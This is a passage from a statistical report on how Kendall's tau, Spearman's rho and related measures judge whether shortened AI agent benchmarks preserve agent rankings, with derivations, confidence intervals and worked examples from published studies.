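The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs. If there are few ties, a tau of 0.89 implies that the AI judge and people order about 150 of these pairs differently. Pairs within the top 20 systems make up 7% of all pairs (190) but 30% of the disagreements (about 46). People ranked the AI judge's top system fifth, and the AI judge ranked people's top system sixth. Some of this disagreement may come from the human ranking, since people judged only 27 queries.

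The overall tau is high because almost any evaluation can tell the weak agents from the good ones. In a large group, half of all pairs combine an agent from the top half with one from the bottom half. Under the normal model, if 90% of all pairs are in the right order, about 97% of these mixed pairs are, but only 83% of pairs within the top half are, which is equivalent to a tau of 0.66. The noise is the same for both kinds of pair, but agents in the same half are closer together.

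A cheap evaluation's tau can rise without any change to the evaluation. The eight agents P to W had three inversions among 28 pairs, for a tau of 0.786. If we add four very weak agents that both rankings put at the bottom in the same order, there are still three inversions, but now among 66 pairs, so tau rises to 0.909. A public leaderboard with many old or weak entries raises tau in the same way for any subset that researchers test with it.

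Search researchers have also noticed this problem. Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, warned that decisions based on fixed tau thresholds are less reliable than people had assumed. They explain that tau tends to be higher when the systems' scores cover a wide range, in a passage quoted by Ferro (2017) in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*.

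Ferro tested what happens when researchers remove the weakest systems before calculating tau, a common practice in the field. The coefficients fell, as expected, but comparisons between evaluation measures led to much the same conclusions. Tau is therefore still useful for comparing two shortened benchmarks on the same group of agents, but much less useful for comparing a tau value from a varied leaderboard with one from a handful of leading agents.

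The composition of a group can also matter for reasons other than spread. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every search system used the AI judge's relevance ratings to reorder its results. Among the top 60 systems, tau between the AI and human rankings fell from about 0.85 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40. The judge stayed the same, so the drop came from the change in the systems. The same could happen to a cheap agent evaluation if developers tune their agents on it.

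### Measures that give more weight to the top

If the leading agents matter most, an evaluator can calculate tau for them alone, as Clarke and Dietz did, or use a coefficient that gives more weight to errors near the top. The best-known such coefficient is tau-AP, which Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson proposed in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (2008). It is named after average precision, a measure of search quality.

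In TREC 8, an evaluation in which assessors judged only the first document that each system returned for a query had a tau of 0.733 with the full evaluation. Tau was 0.955 among the ten worst systems but −0.378 among the ten best, so the smaller evaluation ordered the systems that mattered most worse than chance would.

Tau-AP works down the reduced ranking from second place. For each agent, it asks what share of the agents above it really belong above it according to the reference. It averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1:

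τ_AP = (2/(N − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

N is the number of agents, and the sum runs over places i = 2 to N. C(i) is the number of agents above place i that the reference also puts above the agent in place i. An error between first and second place removes one place's whole share of the sum, while an error between seventh and eighth place removes only a seventh of a share.

Yilmaz and colleagues give two rankings of eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8. The first, 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8, scrambles the top half, and the second, 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6, scrambles the bottom half. Both have a tau of 0.643, but tau-AP is 0.238 for the first and 0.766 for the second. If errors are equally likely everywhere in the ranking, tau-AP equals tau on average, so a tau-AP well below tau suggests that errors are concentrated near the top.

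Tau-AP can still conflict with an evaluator's priorities. In case 1 from the earlier example with agents P to W, three pairs of neighbouring agents swap places, including the top two. In case 2, the best agent, P, falls to fourth.

| Measure | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Tau-AP | 0.602 | 0.714 |
| Overlap of the top 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of the top 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Overlap of the top 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

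Tau-AP gives case 2 the better score, although most people looking for the best agent would rather see it in second place than in fourth. P's fall in case 2 lowers the score at only one place in the reduced ranking, where all three agents above P should be below it, and every other place gets full marks. The combined error that Lanctot and colleagues use is much lower for case 1.

Tau-AP also depends on which ranking is the reference. Exchanging the two rankings in case 2 lowers it from 0.714 to 0.476. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest averaging both directions when neither ranking is authoritative, which gives 0.595 for case 2 and leaves case 1 at 0.602. The original formula assumes there are no ties, but Urbano and Marrero later developed versions that allow them.

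The last three rows of the table use a simpler measure, the overlap of the top k, which is the number of agents in the top k of both rankings, divided by k. It suits an evaluator who will use the cheap benchmark to pick a shortlist and then test the shortlist in full. But it ignores order within the shortlist, so a ranking that reverses the top three still scores 1 for k = 3. The choice of k can also decide the result, since case 1 looks better for the top 2 or 3 but case 2 does for the top 4. Rank-biased overlap, which Ferro also describes, avoids a single cutoff by averaging the overlap at every depth, with less weight on greater depths.

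Overlap is also more sensitive to noise than tau because it has a sharp cutoff. At the ratio of 3.08, where 90% of pairs are in the right order, the normal model predicts that only about 78% of the true top tenth of a large group will be in the measured top tenth. Among 100 agents, the shortlist would miss about two of the ten best.

Zuk and colleagues found a more extreme case in medicine, where researchers had ranked genes by how well their activity predicted cancer patients' outcomes and kept the top few for further study. For the top 1% of genes in six sets of patient data, Zuk and colleagues estimated that a study would need about 1,000 patients before even half of the list was correct. The original lists came from a few hundred patients or fewer.

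## Is tau a stricter test than rho?

Ndzomga calls tau a stricter test of ranking fidelity than rho because tau depends on the number of pairwise errors, whereas rho depends on the squared distances that agents move in the ranking, and because rho "tends to be numerically higher for the same underlying agreement". A subset of tasks that looks good by rho may therefore look worse by tau.

His own results support the second premise. He tests his shortened benchmarks in five ways, which differ in how closely the agents he uses to choose the tasks resemble the agents he ranks. The values below are averages over benchmarks, with the best method of choosing tasks for each.

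| Agents to rank | Rho | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time, all scaffolds | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| One agent at a time, within one scaffold | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Agents that joined the leaderboard later | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Agents with an unfamiliar scaffold | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Rho is higher than tau in every row, by 0.06 to 0.12. But tau is lowest for unfamiliar scaffolds, where rho is in the middle of its range, so which test looks hardest depends on the coefficient. This may be partly because the scaffold test covers seven benchmarks and the others cover eight. Still, if tau were just rho on a lower scale, the two would always put the tests in the same order.

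### Rho also depends on inversions

The first premise is misleading because rho also depends on inversions. Unlike tau, rho weights each inversion by its rank gap, the number of places separating the two agents in the reference ranking.

To see why, let x be an agent's reference place and y its reduced place. An agent drops one place for each agent that overtakes it and climbs one for each agent it overtakes, so y − x is the number of agents that overtake it minus the number it overtakes.

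Now multiply each agent's y − x by its x, and add up the results. Each inverted pair contributes to this sum twice. If the seventh agent overtakes the third, the third agent's drop adds 3 and the seventh agent's climb subtracts 7, a total of −4. That is minus the rank gap. If G is the sum of the rank gaps of all the inverted pairs, then

Σx(y − x) = −G

Both rankings contain the same places, so Σy² = Σx², and the sum of squared differences in the formula for rho becomes

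Σd² = 2Σx² − 2Σxy = −2Σx(y − x) = 2G

Substituting this into the short formula for rho gives

ρ = 1 − 12G/(n(n² − 1))

In case 1 of the example with agents P to W, three pairs of neighbours swap places, so G = 3 and Σd² = 6. In case 2, P falls behind the agents one, two and three places below it, so G = 6 and Σd² = 12.

Durbin and Stuart worked out a relation between rho and inversions in 1951. Sack and Úlfarsson's *Refined inversion statistics on permutations* (2011) calls G the inversion sum and proves an equivalent identity. It also shows that G is the same whichever ranking the gaps are measured in. In case 2, P's gaps with Q, R and S are 1, 2 and 3 in the reference ranking and 3, 2 and 1 in the reduced ranking, and both sets add up to 6.

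Mathematicians who study permutations sometimes use "Spearman's rho" to mean Σd² itself. For example, *Homomesy on permutations with toggling actions* (2023) gives Spearman's rho as twice the inversion sum. In that usage, 0 means the rankings are identical rather than unrelated.

Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig (2015), in *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho*, give the same result for infinitely large groups, where places run from 0 to 1. Tau is 1 minus four times an integral over the inverted pairs, and rho is 1 minus twelve times the same integral with each pair weighted by its gap.

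### When rho is higher than tau

The two formulas together show exactly when rho is higher. With D inversions, tau is 1 − 4D/(n(n − 1)). If g is the mean rank gap of the inverted pairs, then G = Dg, and

(1 − ρ)/(1 − τ) = 3g/(n + 1)

The mean rank gap of all pairs among n agents is (n + 1)/3. The ratio is therefore the mean gap of the inverted pairs divided by the mean gap of all pairs. Rho is higher than tau if the inverted pairs are closer together than an average pair, and lower if they are further apart.

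For eight agents, the average gap is three places. The next table shows how tau-b and rho change as the inverted pairs get further apart.

| Change in the ranking of eight agents | Inversions | Mean gap | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs of neighbours swap (case 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.786 | 0.929 |
| The best agent falls to fourth (case 2) | 3 | 2 | 0.786 | 0.857 |
| The best agent falls to sixth | 5 | 3 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
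| The best agent falls to last | 7 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| The best and worst agents swap | 13 | 3.8 | 0.071 | −0.167 |

Rho can be lower than tau. When the best of the eight agents falls to last place, tau is 0.50 and rho is 0.33. When the best and worst agents swap places, tau is slightly positive and rho is negative.

In practice rho is nearly always higher than tau, because noise mostly swaps agents with similar scores. If the scores of 20 agents follow a normal distribution in both evaluations and tau is 0.80, the inverted pairs are about 2.6 places apart on average, compared with 7 places for all pairs. Rho is lower than tau only when an evaluation makes a few very large errors instead of many small ones. If only one agent is out of place, it has to move more than about two thirds of the length of the ranking, so the best of 20 agents would have to finish fifteenth or lower.

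Tau can be fairly high despite such an error. If the best of 20 agents falls to last and the other 19 stay in order, only 19 of the 190 pairs are inverted, so tau is 0.80. Rho is lower, at 0.71.

The formula also explains why the two coefficients are closer in small groups. Swaps between neighbours have a gap of 1, so the ratio is 3/(n + 1), which is 1/7 for 20 agents but 1/2 for five. In Ndzomga's results, the difference between rho and tau is smallest when he ranks a random fifth of the agents, which is three to eight agents on most of his benchmarks.

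Tau is also lower than rho in other data. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) compares 14 language models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully. Across 50 random subsets, each with 476 of the test's 790 items, rho averages 0.961 and tau 0.910. In a study of 287 runs of one agent, described below, rho was 0.983 and tau 0.898.

### Converting one coefficient into the other

A reader who has only one coefficient can still work out a range for the other. The lower limit for rho follows from the mean gap, which is at most n/2.

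The proof counts groups of three agents. The gap between two agents is 1 plus the number of agents between them, so G equals D plus the number of trios whose top and bottom agents are inverted. In each of these trios, the middle agent can't be in the right order with both of the others, so the trio contains at least two inversions. Each inversion belongs to n − 2 trios, so there are at most D(n − 2)/2 such trios. G is therefore at most D + D(n − 2)/2 = Dn/2, which makes the mean gap at most n/2.

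The ratio (1 − ρ)/(1 − τ) can therefore never exceed 3n/(2(n + 1)), which is just under 1.5 in a large group. This leads to an inequality that Daniels published in 1950:

ρ ≥ (3τ − 1)/2

At a tau of 0.80, rho can be as low as 0.70. If the best of n agents falls to last place and the others keep their order, the reversed pairs are exactly n/2 ranks apart on average, so rho is the lowest possible for that tau.

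For positive tau, the upper limit comes from Durbin and Stuart:

ρ ≤ 1 − (1 − τ)²/2

When tau is 0.80, rho can be at most 0.98. It reaches that maximum when the agents in each inverted pair are as close in rank as possible. For example, if a very long leaderboard has ten equal tiers, and the cheap evaluation puts every agent in the right tier but reverses the order inside each tier, tau is 0.80 and rho is 0.98.

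Schreyer and colleagues proved that rho can reach the Durbin–Stuart limit only at certain values of tau, and they worked out the exact limit at all other values. The difference is tiny. At a tau of 0.70 the exact limit is 0.954 instead of 0.955, and at 0.80 the two limits are equal.

The range from 0.70 to 0.98 is too wide for most purposes, but an assumption about the scores makes it much narrower. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, list the expected values when the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation R:

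τ = (2/π) × arcsin(R)

ρ = (6/π) × arcsin(R/2)

The formula for rho applies to large groups. In a group of n agents, the expected rho is a little lower:

ρ = 6/(π(n + 1)) × (arcsin(R) + (n − 2) × arcsin(R/2))

| Tau | Lowest possible rho, large group | Highest possible rho, large group | Rho for normal scores, large group | Rho for normal scores, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
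| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A tau of 0.80 usually goes with a rho of about 0.95, or 0.93 for 20 agents. An evaluator who has both coefficients can use this relationship to look for large ranking errors. If 20 agents have a tau of 0.80 and a rho of 0.75, at least one agent has probably moved many places in the ranking.

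The table also shows that rho bunches up near 1, which makes it harder to tell good evaluations apart. When tau rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the number of inversions halves. The agents in the remaining inverted pairs are also about half as far apart in rank, so the gap between rho and 1 shrinks to about a quarter, from 0.054 to 0.014.

### One production agent, 574 runs

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports both coefficients for many shortened versions of the same benchmark. The benchmark tests a company's AI agent that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of users a month. The full benchmark has 519 questions written by the company's analysts, and an automated grader passes or fails each answer. A full run takes about three hours.

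She and Lin collected 574 runs of one evolving agent over 52 days, so they were ranking successive runs of that agent rather than different agents on a leaderboard. They used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to design the shortened evaluations and the 287 later runs to test them. The test runs form 41,041 pairs.

They compared four ways to run fewer questions:

- Random sampling draws a new set of questions at random. The results are averages over 20 draws.
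- Caching skips the questions that almost always passed, or almost always failed, in the previous week's runs and reuses the usual result.
- A fixed subset uses the same questions every time. She and Lin sorted all the questions by estimated difficulty, divided them into equal bands, and kept one from the middle of each.
- Adaptive testing chooses each question according to the agent's results so far, so that it is neither too easy nor too hard to be informative.

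Each cell below shows rho, then tau. For the fixed subset, the estimated score combines the subset results with a statistical model's predictions for the other questions.

| Questions | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.884 / 0.715 | 0.924 / 0.764 | 0.883 / 0.719 |
| 100 | 0.911 / 0.751 | 0.930 / 0.770 | 0.923 / 0.760 |
| 200 | 0.957 / 0.829 | 0.972 / 0.859 | 0.972 / 0.873 |
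| 250 | 0.967 / 0.853 | 0.978 / 0.874 | 0.979 / 0.900 |
| 300 | 0.975 / 0.875 | 0.981 / 0.887 | 0.986 / 0.920 |

The normal model predicts the relation between the two coefficients well. For the random subsets of 100 questions, it predicts a rho of 0.918 from a tau of 0.751, and the actual rho is 0.911. For 300 questions, it predicts a rho of 0.979 from a tau of 0.875, and the actual rho is 0.975.

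If we ignore ties, we can also use the ratio formula to estimate how far apart the inverted pairs were. They were about 34 places apart on average with 100 random questions and about 19 with 300, compared with 96 for the average pair of runs. Tripling the number of questions halved the number of inversions, and the remaining inverted pairs were closer together.

At 200 questions, the fixed subset and adaptive testing have the same rho, but adaptive testing has the higher tau, which means it put about 290 more pairs in the right order. Because the rhos are equal, the rank gaps of the inverted pairs have the same total, so the fixed subset inverted more pairs, but with smaller gaps on average. At 250 questions, the rhos are 0.001 apart, while the difference in tau is equivalent to more than 500 pairs. She and Lin also observe that tau separates the methods more clearly.

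At 75 questions, rho is 0.001 higher for random sampling than for adaptive testing, but tau is 0.004 lower. Differences this small may well be chance, so it is sensible to treat the two methods as equally good at that length.

Rho sometimes separates two methods that have the same tau, so tau is not always the more sensitive measure. She and Lin also built fixed subsets by grouping questions that had similar results in past runs. With 75 questions, the grouped subset and the one based on difficulty both have a tau of 0.764, but rho is 0.929 for the grouped subset and 0.924 for the other. With 250 questions, both have a tau of 0.874, but rho is higher for the subset based on difficulty, at 0.978 against 0.974.

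Caching was much better at ranking runs than at estimating their scores. When it ran 38.7% of the questions, its estimated pass rates were off by 4.6 points on average, compared with 1.8 points for a random sample of about the same size. But its rho was 0.963 and its tau 0.846, both slightly higher than for the random sample. One likely reason is that reusing old results shifts the scores of similar runs in the same direction.

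The most accurate method was a version of adaptive testing that models several abilities instead of one. With 200 questions, its average error was 1.03 points, its rho was 0.982 and its tau was 0.894. The developers still adopted the fixed subsets, which are simpler to operate and allow runs to be compared question by question.

She and Lin then tried the fixed subsets, without redesigning them, on 299 runs from five other families of agents. With 200 questions, tau for all 299 runs together was 0.858 when they estimated scores from the subset results alone. Within one family of 51 runs, tau was only 0.355, although the average error in the scores was only slightly higher (1.74 points, compared with 1.49 for all five families). This is most likely because the runs in this family had very similar scores.

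The smallest family had only 12 runs, so we can work out the ranking errors from the two published coefficients. Twelve runs form 66 pairs. If there are no ties, each inverted pair lowers tau by 2/66 and lowers rho by 1/143 for each place separating the two runs in rank.

| Questions | Tau | Rho | Inversions | Sum of rank gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.939 | 0.986 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.758 | 0.881 | 8 | 17 |
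| 300 | 0.848 | 0.958 | 5 | 6 |
| 400 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 |

The calculation gives whole numbers in every row, as it should if there were no ties. With 100 questions, the only errors were two swaps between neighbours. The 200-question subset did worse, which is a reason not to read much into a ranking of 12 items. Neither coefficient alone would have been enough to recover these errors.

These results are limited to data from one company and one benchmark. She and Lin also took the results on the shortened benchmarks from the same runs as the full scores, which tends to raise both coefficients.

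### The same cutoff or an equivalent one

Suppose that an evaluator accepts a shortened benchmark only if its coefficient is at least 0.80. The number of questions needed then depends heavily on whether the evaluator uses tau or rho. The next table shows the smallest number of questions She and Lin tried that reaches each cutoff. The last column uses a rho cutoff of 0.946, the value that the normal model gives for a tau of 0.80.

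| Method | Rho of 0.80 | Tau of 0.80 | Rho of 0.946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Fixed subset | 20 | 150 | 150 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 75 | 150 | 150 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 20 | 100 | 100 |

With the same cutoff of 0.80, tau is stricter than rho and requires two to seven and a half times as many questions. But with equivalent cutoffs, the result is the same for all four methods. It is also the same for caching, which reaches both cutoffs when it runs 32.2% of the questions.

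Tau is stricter only in the sense that a tau of 0.80 is harder to reach than a rho of 0.80. This difference comes from the scales of the two coefficients, so an evaluator who wants a stricter test can raise the cutoff for rho.

The difference in scale does matter when people compare cutoffs. Ndzomga recommends that benchmark operators occasionally run the full benchmark as a check, and choose new tasks only if rho has fallen below 0.75. In the normal model, a rho of 0.75 corresponds to a tau of about 0.55, or 0.58 for 20 agents, well below his headline tau of 0.80. The share of pairs in the right order could therefore fall from 90% to about 78% before the operator chose new tasks. Without the normal assumption, a rho of 0.75 in a large group could correspond to a tau anywhere from 0.29 to 0.83. An operator who wants to keep about 90% of pairs in order would need a rho cutoff of roughly 0.93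 to 0.95.

Equivalent cutoffs give the same result only if the errors are of the usual kind. If an evaluation puts most agents in the right order but badly misplaces one, rho is the stricter test. In the example where the best agent falls to last among 20, the ranking passes a tau cutoff of 0.80 but falls well short of a rho cutoff of 0.93. This kind of error is quite plausible for agents because, for example, a change to the test environment may break one agent's scaffold and leave the others unaffected.

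### Swaps that may be noise

One reasonable objection to using tau as the stricter test is that most of the inversions that lower it are between agents with similar scores, which the reference ranking may itself have in the wrong order. A shortened benchmark could therefore fail the test because of errors in the reference ranking. Vigna similarly objects that disagreements about unimportant items count as much as those about important ones.

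Noise lowers tau more than rho. In the earlier example, two full runs of the same benchmark agree with a tau of 0.72, for which the normal model gives a rho of 0.90. An evaluator who required at least 0.80 from any substitute would reject a full rerun of the benchmark by tau but accept it by rho.

But this doesn't make rho the better measure, because the value expected under noise can also be converted between the two coefficients. If a full rerun would reach a tau of 0.72 and a rho of 0.90, comparing the shortened benchmark's tau with 0.72 or its rho with 0.90 allows for the noise.

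Rho also gives less weight to small differences in rank, which aren't the same as small differences in score. In this report's first example, agents A, B and C scored 62%, 58% and 42%. With 100 tasks, swapping A and B could easily be noise, but swapping B and C would be a serious error. Both swaps are between neighbours, so they lower rho equally. The opposite problem occurs in the crowded middle of a large leaderboard, where ten agents may be within two points of each other. An inversion between the first and last of these spans nine places, so it lowers rho nine times as much as an inversion between neighbours, although it may mean nothing.

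A more direct solution is to calculate tau using only the pairs that the full benchmark can reliably separate. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark of 16 agents, this would leave 64 of the 120 pairs. An inversion among those 64 would be strong evidence of a real problem with the shortened benchmark. However, the result depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses for a reliable difference, and it doesn't measure how well the shortened benchmark orders agents with similar scores.

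Whether close rivals matter depends on the evaluation's purpose. She and Lin's developers compare successive versions of the same agent to find out whether a change helped, so the pairs they care about most are often close. Omitting or down-weighting close pairs would remove much of what they want to know. A company that wants to exclude clearly unsuitable agents can safely ignore most swaps between neighbours.

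### Do they differ in statistical power?

A stricter test could also mean one that detects a real relationship with less data. In this sense, tau and rho barely differ when the relationship is weak. Pinelis (2022), in *Asymptotic relative efficiency of the Kendall and Spearman correlation statistics*, compares them as tests of independence. The paper measures their relative efficiency, the ratio of the sample sizes that two tests need to detect the same weak relationship. For a wide range of smooth statistical models, including the normal one, this ratio is 1, so tau and rho need the same number of items. Pinelis constructs special models in which the ratio isn't 1, but they don't resemble benchmark scores.

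Tau has an advantage when the relationship is strong, as it should be between a benchmark and its shortened version. Xu and colleagues converted each coefficient into an estimate of the correlation R between normally distributed scores, and calculated its efficiency, meaning its precision relative to an ordinary Pearson correlation in large samples. At a correlation of zero, both have an efficiency of 0.912. As the correlation approaches 1, the efficiency is 0.827 for tau and 0.695 for rho, so rho would need about 19% more agents to estimate R equally well. In simulations with 10 and 20 items, the estimate from tau was also less biased than the one from rho.

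Xu and colleagues also derived formulas for how outliers affect the coefficients. Suppose that 2% of the agents have extreme scores in both evaluations, and that these scores are unrelated, so an agent might be at the top of one ranking and the bottom of the other. According to the formulas, tau then falls from 0.80 to about 0.77 and rho from 0.95 to about 0.89. Rho falls by almost twice as much, as expected, because it gives more weight to large errors.

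Tests of independence are of little use for judging a shortened benchmark anyway. She and Lin's random ten-question subsets had an average rho of 0.559 and tau of 0.426. With 287 runs, either value is overwhelming evidence that a subset is related to the full benchmark, but a subset this small is still far too unreliable for choosing between two versions of an agent.

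## How precise is a tau computed from a few dozen agents?

With few agents, the possible values of tau are widely spaced. Fourteen agents form 91 pairs, so without ties each extra inversion lowers tau by 2/91, or about 0.022. The four highest possible values are 1, 0.978, 0.956 and 0.934. Readers can therefore usually work out the number of inversions from a tau printed to three decimals.

### A lead of one pair

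This is useful for interpreting results from PTA-IRT, the method that Duan and colleagues published in September 2026 for evaluating coding agents on a small share of a benchmark. It builds on item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that give each task a difficulty and each agent an ability. It also uses summaries of how earlier agents worked on each task, such as which files they read and what they edited, to help choose the tasks. It then estimates a new agent's full score from its results on those tasks.

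Duan and colleagues tested the method on four versions of SWE-bench, running 10% of the tasks. They used four-fold cross-validation, dividing the models into four groups and testing the method on each group after training it on the other three.

| Version | Tasks | Models | Pairs of models | Effect of one inversion on tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 35 | 595 | 0.003 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 70 | 2,415 | 0.0008 |
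| SWE-bench Full | 2,294 | 14 | 91 | 0.022 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 730 | 14 | 91 | 0.022 |

PTA-IRT had a higher tau than seven older methods on all four versions. Variational inference, a standard way of fitting item response models, came second each time, tied with another method on SWE-bench Full. The next table converts the taus into inversions.

| Version | Tau, PTA-IRT | Tau, runner-up | Inversions, PTA-IRT | Inversions, runner-up |
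|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 0.836 | 0.731 | about 49 | about 80 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.872 | 0.855 | about 155 | about 175 |
| SWE-bench Full | 0.956 | 0.934 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.890 | 0.868 | 5 | 6 |

On both versions with 14 models, the best method leads the runner-up by a single pair. Duan and colleagues give a margin of error for the estimated scores but none for tau, so their results don't show whether a lead of this size would hold for a different group of models. The lead on Lite, about 31 pairs out of 595, is much better evidence.

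The conversion is safe because all 16 taus for these two versions (eight methods on each) match a whole number of inversions. The match also shows that Duan and colleagues put the predictions for all 14 models into one ranking, although the predictions came from four separately trained versions of the method. Each test group had only three or four models, and an average of four taus from groups that small could not equal 0.956.

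Calculated from rho, the rank gaps of the inverted pairs on SWE-bench Pro add up to 6 for PTA-IRT and 11 for variational inference. PTA-IRT inverted one pair fewer than variational inference, and nearly all its inversions were between agents with adjacent ranks.

Duan and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Removing the trajectory summaries from the task-selection step raises the number of inversions from two to four on SWE-bench Full and leaves it at five on Pro. The evidence that the summaries improve the ranking comes mainly from the two versions with more models.

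PTA-IRT's advantage in estimating scores is much clearer. Its estimates on SWE-bench Full were off by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 28.1 for variational inference.

### Why 91 pairs are not 91 observations

The 91 pairs are not independent, so the margin of error can't be calculated as if they were 91 coin tosses. Each of the 14 agents belongs to 13 pairs, so one misplaced agent can produce many inversions. The order of some pairs also fixes the order of others. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. Ninety-one independent pairs could form 2⁹¹ different patterns, but only 14!, or about 2³⁶, of these are possible rankings.

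In the example with agents P to W, tau is 0.786 both when three pairs of neighbours swap (case 1) and when P alone falls to fourth (case 2). Leaving out P raises tau to 0.810 in case 1 but to 1 in case 2, because every inversion in case 2 involves P.

The jackknife turns this idea into a standard error. It recalculates tau n times, leaving out a different agent each time, and measures how much the results vary. Newson (2006), in *Efficient Calculation of Jackknife Confidence Intervals for Rank Statistics*, shows that this needs only one number per agent, its concordant pairs minus its discordant pairs. If Tᵢ is that number for agent i and T is the sum over all agents, the agent's contribution is

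T/(n − 1) − (T − 2Tᵢ)/(n − 2)

Tau is the average of the n contributions, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. For the eight agents, the standard error is 0.11 in case 1 and 0.24 in case 2. Both estimates are rough with so few agents, but the difference is real, because a tau that depends on one agent's position is less certain than one with the same number of inversions spread over several agents.

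The same problem arises when people compare pairs of answers. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four language models by the quality of their research proposals, using 1,200 pairs of proposals, six from each of 200 groups of four. When the bootstrap (explained below) resampled whole groups instead of single pairs, the confidence intervals became 11% to 27% wider. The ranking of the four models still stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

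### The standard error for unrelated rankings

If two rankings are unrelated, the variance of tau has an exact formula. Suppose we build the reduced ranking by inserting the agents one at a time, in reference order. The i-th agent is equally likely to land in any of i places, so it creates between 0 and i − 1 inversions with equal probability, whatever happened before. The variance of that number is (i² − 1)/12. Adding these variances for all n agents gives n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72 for the total number of inversions. Since tau is 1 − 4D/(n(n − 1)), its variance is

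2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))

For 14 agents, this gives a standard deviation of 0.20. If the 91 pairs were independent, it would be only 0.105. In this setting, the 91 pairs give the same precision as about 25 independent ones, and the 5,050 pairs of 101 agents give the same precision as about 220. For a large group of n agents, the equivalent number of independent pairs is roughly 9n/4, so it grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than the number of pairs.

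The usual significance test uses this formula, but the formula is wrong for an interval around a high tau. A reader of Real Statistics' *Kendall's Tau Normal Approximation* tried it with 12 subjects and a tau of 0.727 and got an interval from 0.29 to 1.16, although tau cannot exceed 1. For 14 agents and a tau of 0.80, the same calculation gives 0.41 to 1.19.

The formula gives the spread of tau around 0 when the order of every pair is a matter of chance. When the true tau is 0.80, far fewer pairs are in doubt, so tau varies less. It also varies unevenly, because it can fall further below 0.80 than it can rise above it. If the scores follow the joint normal distribution used in earlier sections, the standard deviation for 14 agents is 0.084, compared with the formula's 0.20.

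### An interval for high values

Fieller, Hartley and Pearson published a better approximation in 1957. It transforms tau to a scale without an upper limit, adds and subtracts the margin of error there, and transforms the results back. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, describe the procedure as follows:

z = ½ ln((1 + τ)/(1 − τ))

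standard error of z = √(0.437/(n − 4))

For a tau of 0.80, z is 1.099. With 14 agents, the standard error is √(0.437/10) = 0.209, so the 95% interval for z is 1.099 ± 1.96 × 0.209, or 0.689 to 1.508. Converting back to tau with τ = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.91.

Bonett and Wright also give a formula for rho, in which the standard error of z is √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)). To compare rho with tau, we can use the rho that the normal model predicts for a tau of 0.80, which is 0.92 for 14 agents and 0.94 for 101.

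| | 14 agents | 101 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for a tau of 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| The same interval as a share of pairs in the right order, without ties | 80% to 95% | 87% to 92% |
| 95% interval for the equivalent rho | 0.71 to 0.98 | 0.91 to 0.96 |

With 14 agents, a tau of 0.80 is therefore compatible with from one pair in twenty to one pair in five being in the wrong order. Rho's intervals look narrower only because rho is on a different scale. Under the normal model, the rho interval for 14 agents converts to taus from 0.55 to 0.93, slightly wider than tau's own interval.

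Bonett and Wright also calculate that, for a tau of 0.80, a 95% interval with a total width of 0.2 requires 27 items and one with a width of 0.1 requires 93. Of the eight benchmarks that Ndzomga studied, four have at least 27 agents and only Terminal-Bench 2.0 has more than 93.

Bonett and Wright recommend the variance for tau only when tau is below 0.8, and cite simulations in which it worked reasonably well with more than 10 items. It assumes that the scores are jointly normal, or would be after an order-preserving transformation of each scale. In addition, the original version applies to tau-a, which equals tau-b only if there are no ties.

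When tau is above 0.8, the approximation understates the standard deviation in small groups. At a tau of 0.89, which is PTA-IRT's result on SWE-bench Pro, it gives a standard deviation of 0.043 for 14 agents, but the exact value under the normal model is 0.057. The formula for rho is accurate up to a rho of about 0.95, although Bonett and Wright's simulations started at 20 items. Evaluators also use it for smaller groups. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), for example, applies it to rankings of ten models. With ten models and a rho of 0.90, the formula gives a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.98.

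The normal model can also assume the wrong kind of error, and tau may then vary more between samples than the model predicts. Daniels and Kendall (1947) showed in *The Significance of Rank Correlations Where Parental Correlation Exists* that the true tau alone does not determine this variation. They gave an upper limit of 2(1 − τ²)/n for the variance. With 14 agents and a true tau of 0.80, the limit allows a standard deviation of 0.23, nearly three times the value for normal scores.

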